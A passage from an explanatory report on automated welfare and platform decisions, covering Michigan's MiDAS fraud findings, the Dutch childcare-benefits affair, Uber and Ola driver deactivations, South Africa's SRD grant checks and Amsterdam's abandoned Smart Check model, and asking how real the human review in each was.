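Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged income. Its system, MiDAS, looked for differences between what claimants and employers reported. The agency never published the exact process, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* pieces it together from lawyers and court documents. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that people might have no reason to check, and gave them ten days to answer. They then received a letter saying they had been charged with fraud. After another 30 days, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

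A lawyer named Gray noticed a sudden rise in fraud cases at Michigan's unemployment agency and told Michigan Public (2015) that the computer was making the decisions. The agency had found more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. It stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and later acknowledged that most cases since 2013 had received no human review at any stage.

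The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

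People also cite a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

The table shows that a fraud finding was much more likely to be upheld if an investigator had handled it, though thousands of findings with human involvement were still overturned. It does not show that investigators halved the error rate, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random and their cases may have been stronger from the start.

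The review covered only people who received a penalty, so it also left out everyone an investigator had cleared. This could make the investigators look worse than they were. Suppose 850 of every 1,000 cases referred to them were wrong, the same share as among the computer-only findings. If the investigators cleared 732 of those and upheld all 150 sound cases, 118 of the remaining 268 findings would be wrong, or 44%, even though the investigators had caught 86% of the software's mistakes. But if only 44% of the referred cases were wrong to begin with, the investigators might have caught none. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities. To distinguish them, the agency would have to publish how many referred cases ended without a penalty.

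In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

Partway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had checked 14,454 cases with "some level of staff involvement" and reversed 6,872 of them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of these reversals, despite the staff involvement, the agency had mistakenly averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so somebody who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to be doing both at once. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the reversed findings may have been correct but impossible to prove.

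Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A phone call before the decision might have made those reversals unnecessary.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax office used a model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent those with the highest scores to an official for a manual check. On paper, a person assessed every application the model selected. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that the official received no information about why an application had scored highly.

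An official who sees only a high score knows only that something may be wrong. She can look for any irregularity in the file, and a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution will seem to confirm the score. She also can't object to an improper reason for the score, because she can't see it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

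Parents and their lawyers, the National Ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the affair. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

The model caused only part of the harm. The tax office also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and it read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit over a minor mistake. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. Giving officials the reasons for each score would have exposed the use of nationality, but it would not have protected a parent who made an honest mistake from an excessive debt.

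### Uber and Ola

Uber gave two different accounts of how it removed drivers for fraud. Its privacy notice listed the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. But when four drivers went to court in Amsterdam, the company said people made the decision. Software detected possible fraud using dozens of rules, a specialist team investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

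In 2021, the district court accepted Uber's explanation because the drivers had not contested it, and in Dutch civil cases an uncontested statement counts as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The court therefore found that there had been meaningful human intervention, though nobody had tested the claim.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the drivers in April 2023. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. It concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before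 deactivating his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

The ruling concerns what Uber could prove. The judges did not watch the team at work, and the two employees may have studied every file, but Uber described a procedure and could not show its results. In the fourth case, one documented conversation was enough proof.

Ola, another ride-hailing company, lost on similar issues. In 2021 the district court classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, by the drivers' union ADCU. On appeal, the judges rejected both companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about their algorithms. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, welcomes this but criticises the appeal court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully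 automated decisions. The *SCHUFA* ruling eased that limit eight months later.

Uber still did not explain the automated part. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the district court held in October 2023 that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties because it had given two drivers more information only about the human review.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that no human intervened when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or when it blocked or permanently removed them for low ratings. Like the invented city's suspensions, a temporary block stops income before any review. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing and says that people now take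 part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 for adults of working age with little or no income. People apply online, and software checks their applications against government databases and bank records. Under the rules that came before the High Court, an applicant could receive R370 a month (about US$23) if their income was below R624.

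The state relied on appeals to correct the software's mistakes. In the judgment *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) records the National Treasury's argument that bank checks were the most reliable proof of income and that an appeal process would limit wrongful refusals. The regulations provided for an independent tribunal, but they barred people from giving it any evidence they had not submitted with their application.

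If a man's sister sends him R800 to pay their mother's electricity bill, the bank check counts the money as income and the system refuses him the grant. He can appeal to a human tribunal, but he can't show it the bill. During litigation, the state conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

It is unclear how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The two organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that outdated unemployment records could exclude 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate was based on the age of the data and how often people change jobs, not on checks of individual refusals. The organisations also cited a fall in approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when stricter regulations took effect in April 2022. But applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million at the same time, so the share approved stayed at 69%. Most of the drop in approvals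 therefore reflects people who did not apply, and refusal records would not include them.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several regulations invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The court also required the state to allow applications in person and, according to the law firm Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025), to accept new evidence on appeal.

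The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. Its planned replacement is on hold until the judgment because officials designed it around the existing rules.

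### Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, then stopped the project because of the city's own records. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The city's tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, so developers adjusted the training data. The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023 and compared the results between groups again.

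The bias had returned in a different form, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

A description written before the trial could truthfully have said that developers had corrected the bias. The city found bias during the trial because it recorded outcomes by group on live cases, and it was willing to act on what it found. Correcting the problem was easier than in the other cases because the city had not yet built its service around the model and owed no refunds.

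Records can also help correct harm after it has happened. Michigan could review 62,784 findings because it still had the case records, and it set out to refund more than $20.8 million.

### The entry that would have shown the difference

In each of the five disputed systems, one specific entry would have revealed the problem to a careful reader.

| Case | Entry | What it would have had to state |
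|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Data-use description for tax records | The software spreads income evenly, but the law requires the actual income for each fortnight |
| Michigan | Outcome if nobody acts | A person who does not answer within ten days can receive a fraud finding that nobody has checked |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Information shown to the reviewer | The official sees that an application scored highly, but not why |
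| Uber | Results of human review | How many flagged drivers the team spoke to, and how many it cleared |
| South Africa | Permitted actions on appeal | The tribunal cannot consider evidence that was missing from the application |

Writing these entries would not necessarily have changed anything. South Africa's ban on new evidence was already public in the regulations, and it still took a court case to challenge it. In Australia, officials knew about the legal problem and left it out of the proposal. A required field for the legal basis of each rule would have made that omission harder, since somebody would have had to leave the field blank or write something false. Michigan and the Dutch tax office might have gained more from writing the entries, if the people in charge did not already know what their staff could see or what happened to unanswered letters.

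### Patterns across the cases

In Australia, Michigan and South Africa, the main fault was a choice about what counted as income and over which period. An added reviewer could correct this only if they could see the choice and had the authority to disregard it. The clearest evidence is the use of quarterly averages in Michigan's staff-handled cases.

All three also made the affected person responsible for correcting the data. Australia and Michigan proceeded if the person did not reply, and South Africa refused evidence that arrived late. These rules are hardest on people who have moved house, are ill or cannot easily get online, and benefit claimants are more likely than most to be in that position.

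Outsiders exposed the problem in all five disputed cases, usually after many people had lost money. The human stage may even have delayed scrutiny, as Green would expect, since Uber's account of two reviewers satisfied a court for two years.

### Limits of learning from scandals

These cases came to light because they harmed many people who could find a lawyer, a union or a journalist. An error that underpays a few hundred families by £20 a week would probably never reach a court. The cases therefore can't show how often descriptions of human oversight are wrong, or which faults are most common.

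Courts and inquiries also answer narrower questions than a researcher would. The Amsterdam judges decided whether Uber had proved its claim, and the South African court decided whether regulations were constitutional. Neither measured how many decisions were wrong. Michigan's agency did count wrong decisions, but it was reviewing its own work.

The missing entry is easier to notice in hindsight. An official who read Robodebt's documentation in 2015 might have seen income averaging as one line among dozens of entries. Robodebt and Uber's fraud detection relied largely on rules that people had written, so these cases offer little evidence about reviewers who oversee a neural network or an AI agent.

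To find out how often descriptions are false, an auditor would have to choose systems at random, including ones nobody has complained about, and compare each description with a sample of that system's case records.
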